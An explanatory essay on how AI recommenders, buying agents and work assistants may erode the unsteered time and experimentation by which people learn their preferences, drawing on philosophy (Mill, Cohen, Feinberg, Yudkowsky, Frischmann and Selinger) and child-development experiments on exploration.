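# Preserving unoptimized space in human life as AI optimization spreads

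## What unoptimized space is and how people learn what they want

Unoptimized space is the part of a person's time, surroundings and choices that no system steers toward a measured target. Software now ranks what people read, buys things on their behalf and plans their working hours, and each system is optimized for some metric. The worry is that as unoptimized space shrinks, people lose the spare time and undirected experimentation by which they find out what they want.

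Take one ordinary day in the life of an office worker. At breakfast she opens the "For You" feed on the social network X. A recommender system, meaning software that selects and ranks content or products for each user, has picked the posts. In the code that X (2026) released in May, a model looks at her past activity and predicts how likely she is to do each of fifteen things with a post, such as like it, reply to it, linger on it, or report it. The system then computes

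score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

with positive weights for actions such as liking and sharing and negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting. The feed's target is therefore predicted engagement: clicks, viewing time and other measured use, in proportions that the company sets.

At lunch, an AI agent, a system that acts for a person instead of only advising, buys her a coffee grinder because it has reached a target price. Amazon's Auto-Buy can make this kind of purchase, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Google's *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* describes a version that offers to buy when the price falls within the shopper's budget but waits for her to confirm.

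Suppose an AI assistant at work is set to maximize the number of tasks she finishes in a week. In the afternoon, it fills every gap in her calendar with the next item from her queue.

Nothing in her day was necessarily bad for her. She liked some of the posts, the grinder was cheap and the work got done. But she might also have wandered into a shop and come out wanting a teapot, and neither the feed's score nor the price threshold accounts for that.

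### Slack, idleness and inefficiency

The feed, the buying agent and the work assistant are all optimizers, meaning systems that pick actions to raise a measured target, such as time spent or predicted satisfaction. They don't shape a walk with the phone switched off, or an hour in a second-hand bookshop where the owner shelves books as they arrive. The difference between optimized and unoptimized space is a matter of degree. Supermarkets put sweets by the till long before anyone ranked a feed, and newspaper editors choose front pages that sell. A recommender adds personalization by fitting its output to data about one person, and it does this again at every visit.

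Slack is different, though the two often go together. It is time, money or attention that a person has not committed to any task. The essay *another look at slack*, a short version of a philosophy article, defines it as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. A law against sleeping under bridges, for example, constrains everyone but binds only people who have no house. By this definition, a person can gain slack when a constraint disappears, when she acquires a buffer against it (the house), or when she finds a way around it. More resources may not ease the constraint that binds hardest, so a pay rise gives little slack to someone who is mainly short of attention.

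Slack is the freedom to choose what to do, which is different from being idle. A worker on call may do nothing all evening yet have no slack, because she cannot leave the house or start anything long. Someone who spends a free afternoon practising the accordion has slack even though she is busy. After a winter in which a team took on too many projects at once, the blogger Raemon passed on a colleague's view that the point of slack is to have room to notice subtle things and think about them. An overloaded person keeps dealing with urgent problems, and her body eventually forces her to rest, but nothing comparable alerts her when she stops noticing subtle things. If that is right, people are bad at recognizing their own loss of slack, which is a reason not to rely only on asking them about it.

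Inefficiency is also different from slack, so defending slack doesn't mean defending slow software. An hour in a queue at a government office is wasted without being slack, because the person waiting isn't free to use it. Software that abolishes the queue frees the hour, but the hour becomes slack only if she gets to keep it. If her work assistant fills it with two more tasks, efficiency has risen and she has no more slack than before. She may even end up with less, since, as *another look at slack* points out, removing a constraint can allow people to compete by giving up their slack and then require them to.

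A person can also have slack without unoptimized space, as when she spends all of a free evening on the feed. A parent cooking for three children may have the reverse, because no system is steering her but she has no time to spare. The worry about AI covers both losses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Discovered and constructed preferences

How much either loss matters depends on where preferences come from. Economics and psychology offer two main accounts.

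On the first view, people already have tastes and discover them through experience. The economist Charles Plott named this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Ferreira and Gravel describe it in *Revealing preference discovery*, people behave inconsistently when they first face an unfamiliar task, but discover stable preferences with enough practice. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) give an everyday example in *Preference Discovery*. One of them had never eaten celeriac and believed it tasted bad. When she finally tried it, she liked it, and she suspects she is missing other good vegetables for the same reason.

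On the second account, people often have no preference to discover until someone asks. Slovic introduces this view in *The Construction of Preference* with an old joke about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In the same way, people construct a preference while choosing, out of whatever stands out in the situation.

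The main evidence Slovic reviews is the preference reversal. In an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. One bet in a typical pair gave 11 chances in 12 to win 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 to lose 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 to win 79 chips and 10 in 12 to lose 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. Yet when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic favours the explanation that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. If the gamblers had already ranked the two bets in their minds, choosing and pricing should have produced the same ranking.

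In 1979 Plott and David Grether set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections, designed an experiment to address them, and found that the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result does not decide between the accounts. Practice may have uncovered people's true rankings, as the discovery hypothesis holds, but penalties would also teach consistency to someone who had no ranking to begin with. Ferreira and Gravel call the evidence for the discovery hypothesis mixed, though they note several experiments in which choices move toward standards of rationality with experience.

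The two accounts may hold for different kinds of preferences. Slovic describes people constructing their preferences when choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments. Whether someone likes celeriac seems much more like a fact that the person discovers by tasting it. But someone may have no settled preference about becoming a nurse or a surveyor until they have done some of the work, talked to people and found reasons.

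The worry about AI differs between these accounts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) generally favours personalization, but raises the possibility that systems which satisfy people's current preferences too perfectly could remove the friction and challenges that lead people to refine those preferences.

If people already have preferences and discover them by trying things, the erosion of unoptimized space means they miss chances to learn what they like. A grocery app that learns from past orders is unlikely to suggest celeriac to someone who has never bought any. If she would like it, she may never find out, and she will eat slightly worse as a result. In principle, researchers could measure this loss by making people try what they have been avoiding and seeing whether they keep choosing it.

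If preferences are constructed, the loss is that an optimizer shapes what a person comes to want, rather than that she misses something she would have liked. It arranges the order of the options, the default and the comparison on the screen to raise its own metric, and her preference forms from these. This loss is harder to measure because she has no earlier, truer preference to compare with the new one. Protection is also harder to define, because every choice is presented in some way, and a preference formed by a chance display in a shop window is as constructed as one formed by a feed. A defender of unoptimized space has to argue that it matters whether someone arranged the presentation for a purpose, or whether the chooser had the time and alternatives to resist it.

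Slovic reports two responses to a similar problem. He and two colleagues, writing about surveys that ask people to put a price on environmental protection, wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The philosopher Douglas MacLean, writing about doctors who help patients choose a treatment, accepted that the doctor helps build the preference and asked that this happen consciously and without domination. Both proposals set a standard for the process rather than the outcome. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement was not designed to meet either standard.

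### The unknown restaurant

The theory of exploration and exploitation describes a tradeoff in learning by trial, between trying options of unknown value (exploration) and repeating the best option known so far (exploitation). *Preference discovery and experimentation* (2017) applies this tradeoff to taste. Each choice of uncertain value gives a person some enjoyment now and some information about herself for later. In the paper's example, Alice prefers option *b* to option *u* today if she will walk to work tomorrow in any case. If she will face the same choice tomorrow, she prefers *u* today so that she can find out whether she likes it.

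Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, illustrates the trade-off with the choice between a reliable restaurant and a new one. To put numbers on this, suppose a diner has 50 meals left and a familiar restaurant is worth 6 per meal. An unknown one is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10, and one visit reveals its value.

If she always goes to the familiar place, her 50 meals are worth 50 × 6 = 300 in total. If she tries the new place first, that meal is worth 5 on average, and she eats the remaining 49 at whichever restaurant is better. The new place has a 0.6 probability of being worse than 6, in which case she goes back to the familiar one, and a 0.4 probability of being better, in which case its average value is 8. Each later meal is therefore worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.8 on average, and the expected total is 5 + 49 × 6.8 = 338.2.

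The experiment fails six times out of ten. When it does, she has one dinner about 3 points worse than usual and learns only not to return. In the other four cases, she gains 2 points a meal for 50 meals. The possible gain outweighs the risk only if she has enough meals left. With one meal left, trying the new place loses 1 point on average, and with two left it still loses 0.2. With three or more, she comes out ahead on average.

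If a system chooses for her and always picks the restaurant with the higher current estimate, it compares 6 with 5 and books the familiar place. Dinner there provides no information about the other restaurant, so the system makes the same choice every evening and never tries the unknown place, however many meals are left. Its records still look excellent, because none of its fifty bookings led to a dinner below expectations.

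The problem is the short horizon, not optimization itself. A system that maximized the total over all 50 meals would send her to the new place on the first night. Real recommenders fall between these cases. X's feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow and lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, but it still ranks the unfamiliar posts by predicted engagement.

Gopnik gives two reasons to explore early. A learner knows least at the start, and she has the most time left to use what she finds. Gopnik's larger claim is that human childhood evolved as a protected period for this exploration. She also describes how a learner gets stuck by making only small changes and keeping each one that helps. The learner ends up with an option that is better than any similar one, and stays with it even if a very different option would be much better. A music service that offered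 only songs similar to those a listener already plays would search in this way. Some randomness early on helps a learner avoid getting stuck, but it also means spending time on bad options.

People can get stuck even without software. Delaney and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 646 people spent a small budget on imaginary fruit over 10 or 20 rounds. The ten fruits had true values between 50 and 80 points, which were converted into money. Participants could also always buy "bread", which they knew was worth 65. They saw a rough estimate of each fruit's value and learned the true value only by buying a unit.

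Only 16% of participants given 10 rounds tried every good, compared with 50% of those given 20 rounds. About 85% of the 20-round group had been offered every good at some point. Participants also sampled less over time, and three quarters of the 20-round group tried nothing new in their last five rounds. Some of that is sensible, since a discovery near the end is worth little, as with the diner's last meal. But by the end, only 58% of this group had tried all the fruits that were better than bread.

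Participants' guesses were right on average at the start, but after 20 rounds they undervalued the fruits they had not tried by about 15 points. This happened because people buy the fruits they overrate and discover the mistake, but never try the ones they underrate. Participants with the larger budget were more likely to try every fruit (36% against 27%). The authors had expected this, since someone who will buy more later has more to gain from learning which fruits are good.

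The experimenters assigned the tastes, so the experiment assumes the discovered account and cannot support it against the constructed one. It also involved no recommender. The loss was moderate, since the 20-round group earned about 90% of what was possible, and part of the shortfall came from plain mistakes. The experiment does show that people who must pay for each trial often stop too soon, so even in a world without optimizers, people would not fully discover their tastes. A good recommender could improve on that.

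Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig add in *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025) that choices eventually stabilize, but not necessarily at true preferences. Steady behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a person, or a system trained on her behaviour, has found what she likes, because she may only have stopped looking.

### Four questions for the evidence

The claim that AI erodes the conditions for learning what one wants is really several claims, and they could come apart.

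1. Do people need undirected trial to form preferences? They clearly need trial of some kind. The doubtful word is "undirected", since a well-informed guide might pick better experiments than chance does. If it could, a shrinking unoptimized space would matter much less, at least for tastes that people discover.

2. Do optimizers change what people want? A preference shift is a change in the person, as distinct from a change in what a system knows about her. Suppose a feed shows someone more gardening videos each month and she watches them all. The system may have found an old interest or produced a new one, and the viewing record looks the same in both cases.

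3. Do optimizers reduce the variety of what people try, or the time they have for trying it? Variety itself has two measures. Choice diversity is how varied one person's choices are, and distinctiveness is how far they differ from other people's. A system could widen everyone's listening and still leave everyone listening to the same songs. Time needs separate evidence, because an hour that software saves may go to rest, to more work or back to the feed.

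4. Can AI be built to leave room? The restaurant example suggests that a longer horizon would help, but a system that explores on a person's behalf is still steering her. Designers would have to show that she keeps the ability to look around for herself, and that she will put up with the bad dinners this involves.

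## Philosophical arguments for leaving part of life unsteered

The best-known defence of letting people experiment without direction is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill opposed the rule of custom and argued that people should be free to try out different ways of living as long as they bear the risk themselves.

1. Customs record what other people have learned, but their experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it.
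2. Even a sound custom may not suit a person whose character or circumstances are unusual.
3. Even a custom that suits her gives her no practice in judging or desiring if she follows it only because it is the custom. People improve these abilities, like their muscles, only by using them.
4. So adults should treat custom as evidence and choose their own way of living.

Mill's complaints that customs rest on narrow experience and fit individuals badly apply less to personalized advice. He compares a life to a coat, which fits only if a tailor makes it to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. A recommender that draws on one person's data is more like a tailor than like a custom. Suppose a careers service correctly predicts that a school leaver would be happier as a surveyor than as a nurse. The advice rests on wide experience and fits her, so only Mill's point that judgement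 improves with practice gives her a reason not to simply obey. Mill accepts that someone might go safely down a good path without using her own judgement, but he thinks the kind of person she is matters as well as what she does.

The point about practice combines a psychological claim, that unused judgement weakens, with a claim about value, that using one's judgement is part of a good life. Neither is an objection to advice. A school leaver who asks for the service's reasons and argues with them is exercising her judgement, perhaps more than a classmate who picks a career at random. The argument applies more strongly to an AI agent that acts without asking, and most strongly to large choices, because small ones, such as which coffee grinder to buy, do little to develop character.

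Mill adds that other people benefit from experiments in living. He concedes that few of these experiments would improve on existing practice, but everyone can copy the few that do. If so, a person who considers only her own enjoyment will experiment less than would be best for everyone, and a system that maximizes her satisfaction will lead her to do the same. Mill thought variety was disappearing in his own time, as people read the same things and went to the same places. He blamed education, trade and better communications, among other causes, and feared that the loss of variety would make Europe stagnate. Europe didn't stagnate, which is a reason to be careful with similar predictions about AI.

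### Selves formed in the gaps

Mill wanted people to have desires of their own, and wrote that someone without them has no more character than a steam engine. One objection is that parents, language, friends and fashion shape every person's desires before she can choose anything, so AI may add nothing new.

In *What Privacy Is For*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2013) argues that no self exists before culture. People develop gradually, among relationships and habits they did not choose, and gain some independence by playing with them, as when they work around rules, try things out and make use of chance encounters. In her view, this play needs places where the influences on people don't fit together perfectly.

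Commercial surveillance closes such places through what Cohen calls modulation, in which a system continuously monitors a person and adjusts what she sees in response to her behaviour, following a logic she does not control. Cohen concludes that the law should preserve gaps between systems, a condition she calls semantic discontinuity. *Room for Maneuver* (2012), a Balkinization essay for a symposium on Cohen's book on the idea, explains the term as gaps, flexibilities and inconsistencies in systems of digital control.

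A teenager who is quiet at school might try being the funny one at a chess club. If the school and the club share no records, she can fail at being funny and go back to school as before. If every place she goes uses the same profile of her, the club's software may class her as quiet and pair her with other quiet players. She then has fewer chances to find out whether she enjoys being funny, even though nobody has forbidden it.

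This suggests a reply to the objection. Parents, teachers and friends also adjust to a person, but they want different things for her and each sees only part of her life, so she can play one off against another. A feed ranked by predicted engagement has the same target at every visit and uses a record of how she responded last time. Even separate apps may push her in the same direction if they all maximize viewing time.

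In *Rethinking Privacy*, William Simon is unconvinced by this style of argument. He thinks social influence can be benign, and complains that critics such as Cohen borrow an idea of power from Michel Foucault that is so vague that almost any social force looks sinister. He has a point, since villagers whose neighbours watched them closely had few gaps in Cohen's sense, and some still grew up independent. Whether modulation does more damage than neighbours do is an empirical question that a theory of the self cannot answer.

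The objection does rule out defining the harm as a departure from preferences that nothing has influenced. Critics must either judge how preferences form or find some other baseline they can measure, as some researchers who model recommender systems have tried to do.

### The child's open future

Adults cannot leave a child's preferences alone, since raising a child means shaping them. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on this shaping, the child's right to an open future. Some rights, such as the right to choose one's religion, can be exercised only by adults, but Feinberg held that they are kept in trust for the child and that other people can violate them in advance. For example, cutting off an infant's legs would violate its later right to walk down the street, even though it cannot walk yet. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001)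 discusses a test case, *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, reconstructs the reasoning in steps:

1. Adults have autonomy rights, which protect certain choices.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for them without a very strong justification.
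3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have these rights.
4. So, once they are adults, nobody may make those choices for them without such a justification.
5. So nobody may make those choices for them now.

Millum thinks the last step fails. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now, and a young child is not yet autonomous. In his example, Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu a pen, and Bailu has permission even if Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. Little depends on a pen, though, whereas an adult may be unable to reopen an option that her parents closed. But that reason for protecting children comes from their future interests, and Feinberg's derivation was supposed to need only the rights of adults.

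How much the right protects is also unclear. Parents cannot keep open every option an adult might want, because an hour spent on violin leaves one less hour for swimming. The right could require them to keep open only a reasonable range, but Millum objects that Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options belong in it. The right could also protect only the child's developing capacity to choose, which Millum considers too uncontroversial to settle real disputes. This version may matter more for AI, because people who agree that children need this capacity can still disagree about whether feeds and assistants impair it.

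Defenders of an open future also have to account for the ways life without AI limits people's futures. Families pass on religions and tastes, advertisers teach children to want particular cereals, and poverty closes off options without anyone steering. An algorithmic feed might be the first place where a girl in a strict household sees other ways to live. Taking it away would then narrow her future, even though it would leave more of her life unoptimized.

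Feinberg's argument can accommodate this example, since it limits what parents may do and counts open options regardless of what closes them. The best reply to the objection is that old influences don't excuse a new one that makes matters worse. But then the fair comparison is between the girl's life with the feed and the life she would actually have without it, and making that comparison requires data. It also follows that unoptimized space is worth little to someone who has nothing to do in it.

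### Help that leaves nothing to steer

A person can have many options and still have little influence over how her life turns out. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains how a helper could cause this. He defines optimization as the ability to push the future toward outcomes one prefers, and helping as pushing another person's future in roughly the direction she is already pushing it. Human helpers cannot predict or control very much, so they leave plenty for her to do, but a far more capable helper might leave her little.

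Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers in being helped. Help can be so strong that it breaks the link between a person's choices and what happens to her. A person may also believe that help is so reliable that she stops trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. A helper could avoid the second danger by pretending that it would not step in, but Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not merely to believe that they do.

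His example of the first danger involves money. An AI wants a woman to end up with at least $1,000,000 and predicts that she will earn $999,750 by her own efforts. It gives her $250 and leaves. On one view she has done 99.975% of the work. On another, her efforts made no difference, because if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. Writing *E* for her predicted earnings, this policy brings her to

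max(*E*, $1,000,000)

so no change in *E* below a million affects the result. Now suppose a different AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 whatever she is going to do. She ends up with

*E* + $1,000,000

which comes to $1,999,750, and every dollar she earns is an extra dollar. The second AI gave her 4,000 times as much money and left her more control.

One objection is that the woman's work still matters, because once she has her $250, she will have only $250 if she stops working. Yudkowsky answers by comparing the case to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on its forecast of someone's choice. If the forecast is reliable, the kind of person who would do nothing gets the million. This answer depends on very accurate prediction, and a shopping agent doesn't forecast a life in such detail. But a helper that waits can produce the same result without any forecast. Suppose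 an assistant at work finishes whatever its user leaves undone, so that the weekly total is always 40 tasks, whether she does 35 of them or 5.

Yudkowsky accepts an odd consequence of this example. If the generous AI had chosen its flat gift in order to bring the woman to exactly $1,999,750, she would have lost control again, even though the AI's action would have been the same. He argues that the AI's reasoning matters because people sometimes care how a result comes about. A person trying to cure cancer doesn't mind who finds the cure, but she may mind who runs her life. A reader's comment under the essay offers a simpler test, asking what the helper would have done if the woman had worked more or less hard. Some designers of AI assistants use a related measure called empowerment, which is how much a person's actions can influence what happens next.

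Yudkowsky is writing about control, but such help would also interfere with learning. If a helper secretly replaced every dish the diner at the unknown restaurant was going to dislike, she would eat well, but she wouldn't learn whether to return.

*Free to Optimize* proposes improving the rules people live under and leaving individual cases alone. People build aeroplanes by learning how gravity works, not by praying for an exception to it. A powerful helper could likewise give people better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and let them make their own plans. Yudkowsky takes the idea from the legal practice of following precedent, which makes the law predictable. A chronological feed of posts from followed accounts is a small example, because readers know what will happen if they follow someone.

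One reader doubted that good rules for human life could be that simple, and suspected they would be complicated enough to amount to another mind in charge. Yudkowsky himself rates modern law a failure because nobody can know all of it. But simple rules make no exception for the person whose troubles nobody foresaw.

### Freedom to be off

A person with a single AI helper can still go elsewhere, but the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger consider what would happen if optimizers made up the whole environment. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2020) starts from the premise that people can reasonably hold different views of a good life. A society that respects this has to build surroundings that let people pursue different lives. Surroundings that optimize everyone for one target cannot do this, because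 they shape people's tastes as well as satisfying them. Frischmann and Selinger conclude that people need the freedom to be off, meaning the ability to get away from such systems, and freedom from "engineered determinism", meaning surroundings that settle in advance what people will want and do.

Frischmann and Selinger rely mainly on a thought experiment. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether a person would plug into a machine that could simulate any experience they wanted. Frischmann and Selinger imagine a version without the plug, in which a network of sensors and software covers the earth and gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. They point out in *Utopia?* (2016) that people have to experiment to find out what they like, and that this system would try to eliminate experimenting because it adds to the social cost. The lowest-cost way to make people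 happy may be to lower their expectations until they are easy to please.

This is the most direct argument that optimization would remove the trial by which people learn what they want. But it depends heavily on the phrase "at the lowest social cost". A system that valued what people learn over a lifetime would accept some experiments that turn out badly, as the diner with 50 meals left should. The authors' appeal to intuition is weaker. They expect most people to refuse to plug in even if life on the machine would be identical, and to refuse to unplug if they learned they were already on it. They explain both refusals as a sensible bet on free will, but a bias toward the status quo would explain them equally well.

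Many people want the help, however. When Frischmann and Selinger put their thought experiment to the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy. Cohen observes that people willingly take part in personalization for the discounts and convenience. Mill seems to support them too, since he thought a sensible person's way of living was best because it was her own, and her own way might be to delegate.

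Frischmann and Selinger reply that wants formed in an environment cannot justify that environment. But they admit that earlier generations engineered today's love of free will, and Frischmann told The Economist that civilizations have been re-engineering humanity for millennia. If being engineered doesn't discredit a love of free will, the same is true of a love of the feed. Their better argument is that deferring to people's choices makes sense only if people are able to choose, so that deference cannot justify taking the ability away from later generations. This is a good argument against a machine that covers the earth, but it does not show that an adult is wrong to let a feed pick tonight's videos. In *Thoughts on techno-social engineering of humans and the freedom to be off*, Frischmann warns that people weigh the costs and benefits of each small step without considering where the steps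 lead. That is a reason to look ahead, but someone still has to show that letting a feed pick videos leads toward such a machine.

A stronger reply appeals to what the person herself wants. She may have meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences and how they may be changed. For example, she may want help finding videos but not want to become someone who watches them every night. Yudkowsky describes a desire not to be "optimized too hard" by an outside agent, and a helper that serves her wants has to respect that one too. This reply doesn't persuade someone who has thought about it and doesn't mind being optimized. Mill tells people who don't want liberty that they may still learn from those who use it, but this only gives them a reason to leave room for other people.

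Refusing AI help is also harder on some people than others. A lawyer who refuses it can pay someone to compare insurance policies, but a cleaner with two jobs can't afford to, and an AI agent that did it for her might give her the only free hour of her week. Mill noticed a similar inequality in Victorian England, where only people with a title or high rank could do as they liked without losing the respect of others.

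The best reply is to stop relying on individuals to refuse the tools. In *Utopia?*, Frischmann and Selinger accept that canes, wheelchairs and cars can extend what people can do, so their argument doesn't require rejecting all assistance. They also explain that "just don't use it" is poor advice because employers expect more when a tool frees people's time, much as a country built around cars makes it impractical for many people to walk to work. A rule that stopped employers from adding work to fill the time saved would protect cleaners as well as lawyers.

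People with little money may also face steering they cannot refuse. Cohen warns against matching disability benefits precisely to a person's needs, and against monitoring in real time the food purchases of people on Medicaid, the US health programme for those with low incomes. Someone whose benefits depended on her shopping record would have good reason not to buy anything unusual. However, less precise benefits will sometimes give people more or less than they need.

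### Which premises need data

Some of these conclusions don't depend on data. High satisfaction cannot by itself justify a system that also shapes what people want, because the system could raise satisfaction by making people easier to please. Getting what one wants is also different from influencing what one gets, as the example of the two gifts of money shows. And since every preference has outside causes, critics of AI have to explain what is wrong with the particular way it shapes preferences.

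How much unoptimized space people need, and whether AI is reducing it, are questions of fact. Each argument relies on at least one factual premise that evidence could undermine.

| Argument | Factual premise | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | People who rarely choose become worse at judging and desiring | People who delegate for years choose as well as before when they have to |
| Cohen | People develop independence in the gaps between systems | Closely tracked people try new roles and change their minds as often as others |
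| Feinberg | Steering in childhood closes options that adults cannot reopen | Heavily steered children acquire the missing skills and interests later |
| Yudkowsky | Strong, reliable help weakens people's effort or makes it irrelevant | Helped people keep trying, and their results still depend on what they do |
| Frischmann and Selinger | Optimizers cut back on experimenting because it is costly | People who use optimizers try a wider range of things |

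Mill's premise matters most for the question of whether people need to try things without direction. If he is right, people lose something when they follow even perfect recommendations without thinking.

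## Experiments on exploration in childhood and adolescence

Mill's premise that judgement improves with practice is hard to test on adults, because researchers can't stop a group of people from making choices for ten years and then measure their judgement. Psychologists have instead compared people of different ages on the same task. Much of this work is relevant to Gopnik's hypothesis that human childhood evolved as a protected time for trying things out.

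### A search that cools

Human childhood is long and requires a lot of energy. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of 7, whereas children in foraging societies cannot support themselves until at least 15. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the calories the child burns at rest, compared with about 20% for an adult's. Gopnik explains this by arguing that nobody can be very good at exploring and at getting things done at the same time. Focus, planning and self-control help with a known task but draw attention away from everything else. If adults supply the food, a child can put off acquiring these skills and spend years learning how her surroundings work, then use that knowledge to support herself later.

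Gopnik compares this sequence to simulated annealing, a computer search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The search starts at a high "temperature", where it makes large random jumps and often accepts a worse option than the one it has. As the temperature falls, it accepts fewer worse options and settles on one.

Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, use a standard formula for choices of this kind. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to

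exp(*q* / *τ*)

where *q* is the option's estimated value and *τ* is the temperature. Take the diner who rates her familiar restaurant at 6 and the unknown one at 5. At a temperature of 5 she tries the unknown place 45% of the time. At 1 she tries it 27% of the time, and at 0.2 less than 1%.

Childhood may instead be long because a large brain takes a long time to grow, or because children need the years to learn hunting and other skills from adults. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* proposes that infants first learn general patterns without pursuing goals, and that the way they learn changes when the helpless period ends. Experiments can show whether children explore more than adults, but not why childhood became so long.

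### What young children notice

Gopnik's laboratory often uses a "blicket detector", a box that an experimenter secretly controls so that it lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. In one experiment, children and adults had to work out whether single blocks started the machine or it needed a combination. Both groups first thought that single blocks were more likely. They then saw evidence for one principle or the other, followed by an ambiguous pattern with new blocks, and had to start the machine themselves. The groups did equally well when the evidence pointed to single blocks, but when it pointed to combinations, only the children put the right combinations on the machine. Gopnik and colleagues found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru, and low-income children in the American preschool programme Head Start also did well.

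A second experiment tested how participants explained people's behaviour. They might see Mary and Josie both play on a trampoline and both avoid a diving board, which suggests that the trampoline is safe rather than that Mary is brave. Preschoolers gave whichever explanation fitted what they had seen. Six-year-olds, like adults, explained the behaviour by personality even when the evidence pointed to the situation.

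When the researchers extended both tasks to older children, adolescents, like adults, were much less likely than younger children to infer the unusual rule in the machine task. In the task about people, adolescents were as flexible as preschoolers and more flexible than schoolchildren or adults. If that result is right, exploration may return in adolescence for social questions, at about the time when friends and partners begin to matter more.

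These tasks measure what people conclude from evidence that someone shows them. They reveal little about what people would try if left alone, which is the concern behind preserving unoptimized space.

### The learning trap

In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, Liquin and Gopnik (2021) let participants choose. The sixteen yellow blocks were of four kinds, with black stripes, white stripes, black spots or white spots. Blocks called "zaffs" made a machine show a happy face and earned the player a sticker. The others made it show a sad face and lost the player two stickers. For some players, for example, white striped blocks lost stickers and the other three kinds earned them, so the true rule depended on both colour and pattern.

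Players started with four stickers (adults had stars, worth two cents each) and saw the blocks one at a time. They could put each block on the machine or put it away. If they put it away, they lost no stickers or stars, but they never found out what it would have done.

This can let false beliefs persist. Suppose an adult sees a white striped block lose and concludes that all white blocks lose. She then never tries the white spotted blocks, so she doesn't learn that they would have won. The shoppers in Delaney and colleagues' fruit experiment similarly kept undervaluing fruits they had never bought.

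In the first study, 10% of 42 adults could sort the four kinds correctly at the end, and 69% followed a rule based on colour alone or pattern alone. In the second study, 70% of 64 children aged four to seven sorted them correctly. This comparison overstates how well the children did, because the researchers had excluded another 31 whose answers contradicted what they had seen. In the third study, the researchers dropped this filter and gave 64 new children and 45 new adults the same test.

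| Third study | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning blocks that players tried | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated chance of trying a block they expected to lose | 76% | 29% | 6% |
| Average stickers or stars at the end | 8.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 |

The children still learned more than the adults. The odds of ending with the true rule rather than a one-feature rule were about ten times higher for the younger children than for adults, and more than three times higher for the older children. Players of any age who tried more blocks were more likely to learn the rule. After accounting for the number of blocks tried, the researchers found no further effect of age.

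The researchers also asked players to guess what each of the first four blocks would do, after they had decided whether to try it but before they saw any result. They found no evidence that children and adults guessed differently. But adults nearly always put away the blocks they expected to be penalized for trying, while the youngest children usually tried them anyway, although nearly all the children knew the penalty.

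Exploring left participants with fewer stickers. Someone who put every block on the machine would finish with 4 + 12 − 8 = 8 stickers, and the youngest children finished only slightly above that. Someone who followed a one-feature rule perfectly from the start would finish with 12, and someone who followed the true rule would finish with 16. The adults, who acted on a false rule, therefore finished with more stickers than the four- and five-year-olds, who discovered the true one.

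In a fourth study, the experimenters chose which blocks each player tested. Some players tested all four kinds, as a young child would, and others tested only three, as an adult typically would. With all four kinds, 59% of four- and five-year-olds and 43% of adults learned the true rule. With three, 16% of the children and 6% of the adults did. Children who saw only what adults usually see made the same mistake as adults, which is good evidence that experience matters more than age in this task.

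This study also gives some evidence against the view that trial has to be undirected. The children had no choice about which blocks to test, yet those who tested all four kinds did about as well as the children in the third study, who chose for themselves. They needed to see the fourth kind of block, and a teacher could have shown it to them, as could a recommender designed to do so. But the experimenters knew which evidence the adults were missing because they already knew the rule, and someone guiding a teenager toward a career has no such knowledge.

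The fourth study also suggests why exploring might suit a protected child. After the test, the experimenters told each player a rule and offered four more blocks. Children in the version with the true rule gained 1.7 stickers on average, and adults gained 2.6. The children knew the true rule but still gained less than the 2 stickers an adult would have gained by perfectly following a one-feature rule on the same blocks. They fell short because they kept putting the losing block on the machine. This fits Gopnik's idea that the benefit of exploring comes later in life, but the experiment was far too short to test for a later benefit.

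Gopnik's account also requires someone to look after the young while they explore. In an experiment she describes, young rats approached a cue that led to a shock rather than an uninformative one, whereas adult rats do the opposite. The young rats were especially likely to approach the shock cue when their mother was present, and other researchers have found a similar effect of a parent's presence in preschoolers. A parent gives the young slack by shielding them from the constraint that makes adults careful.

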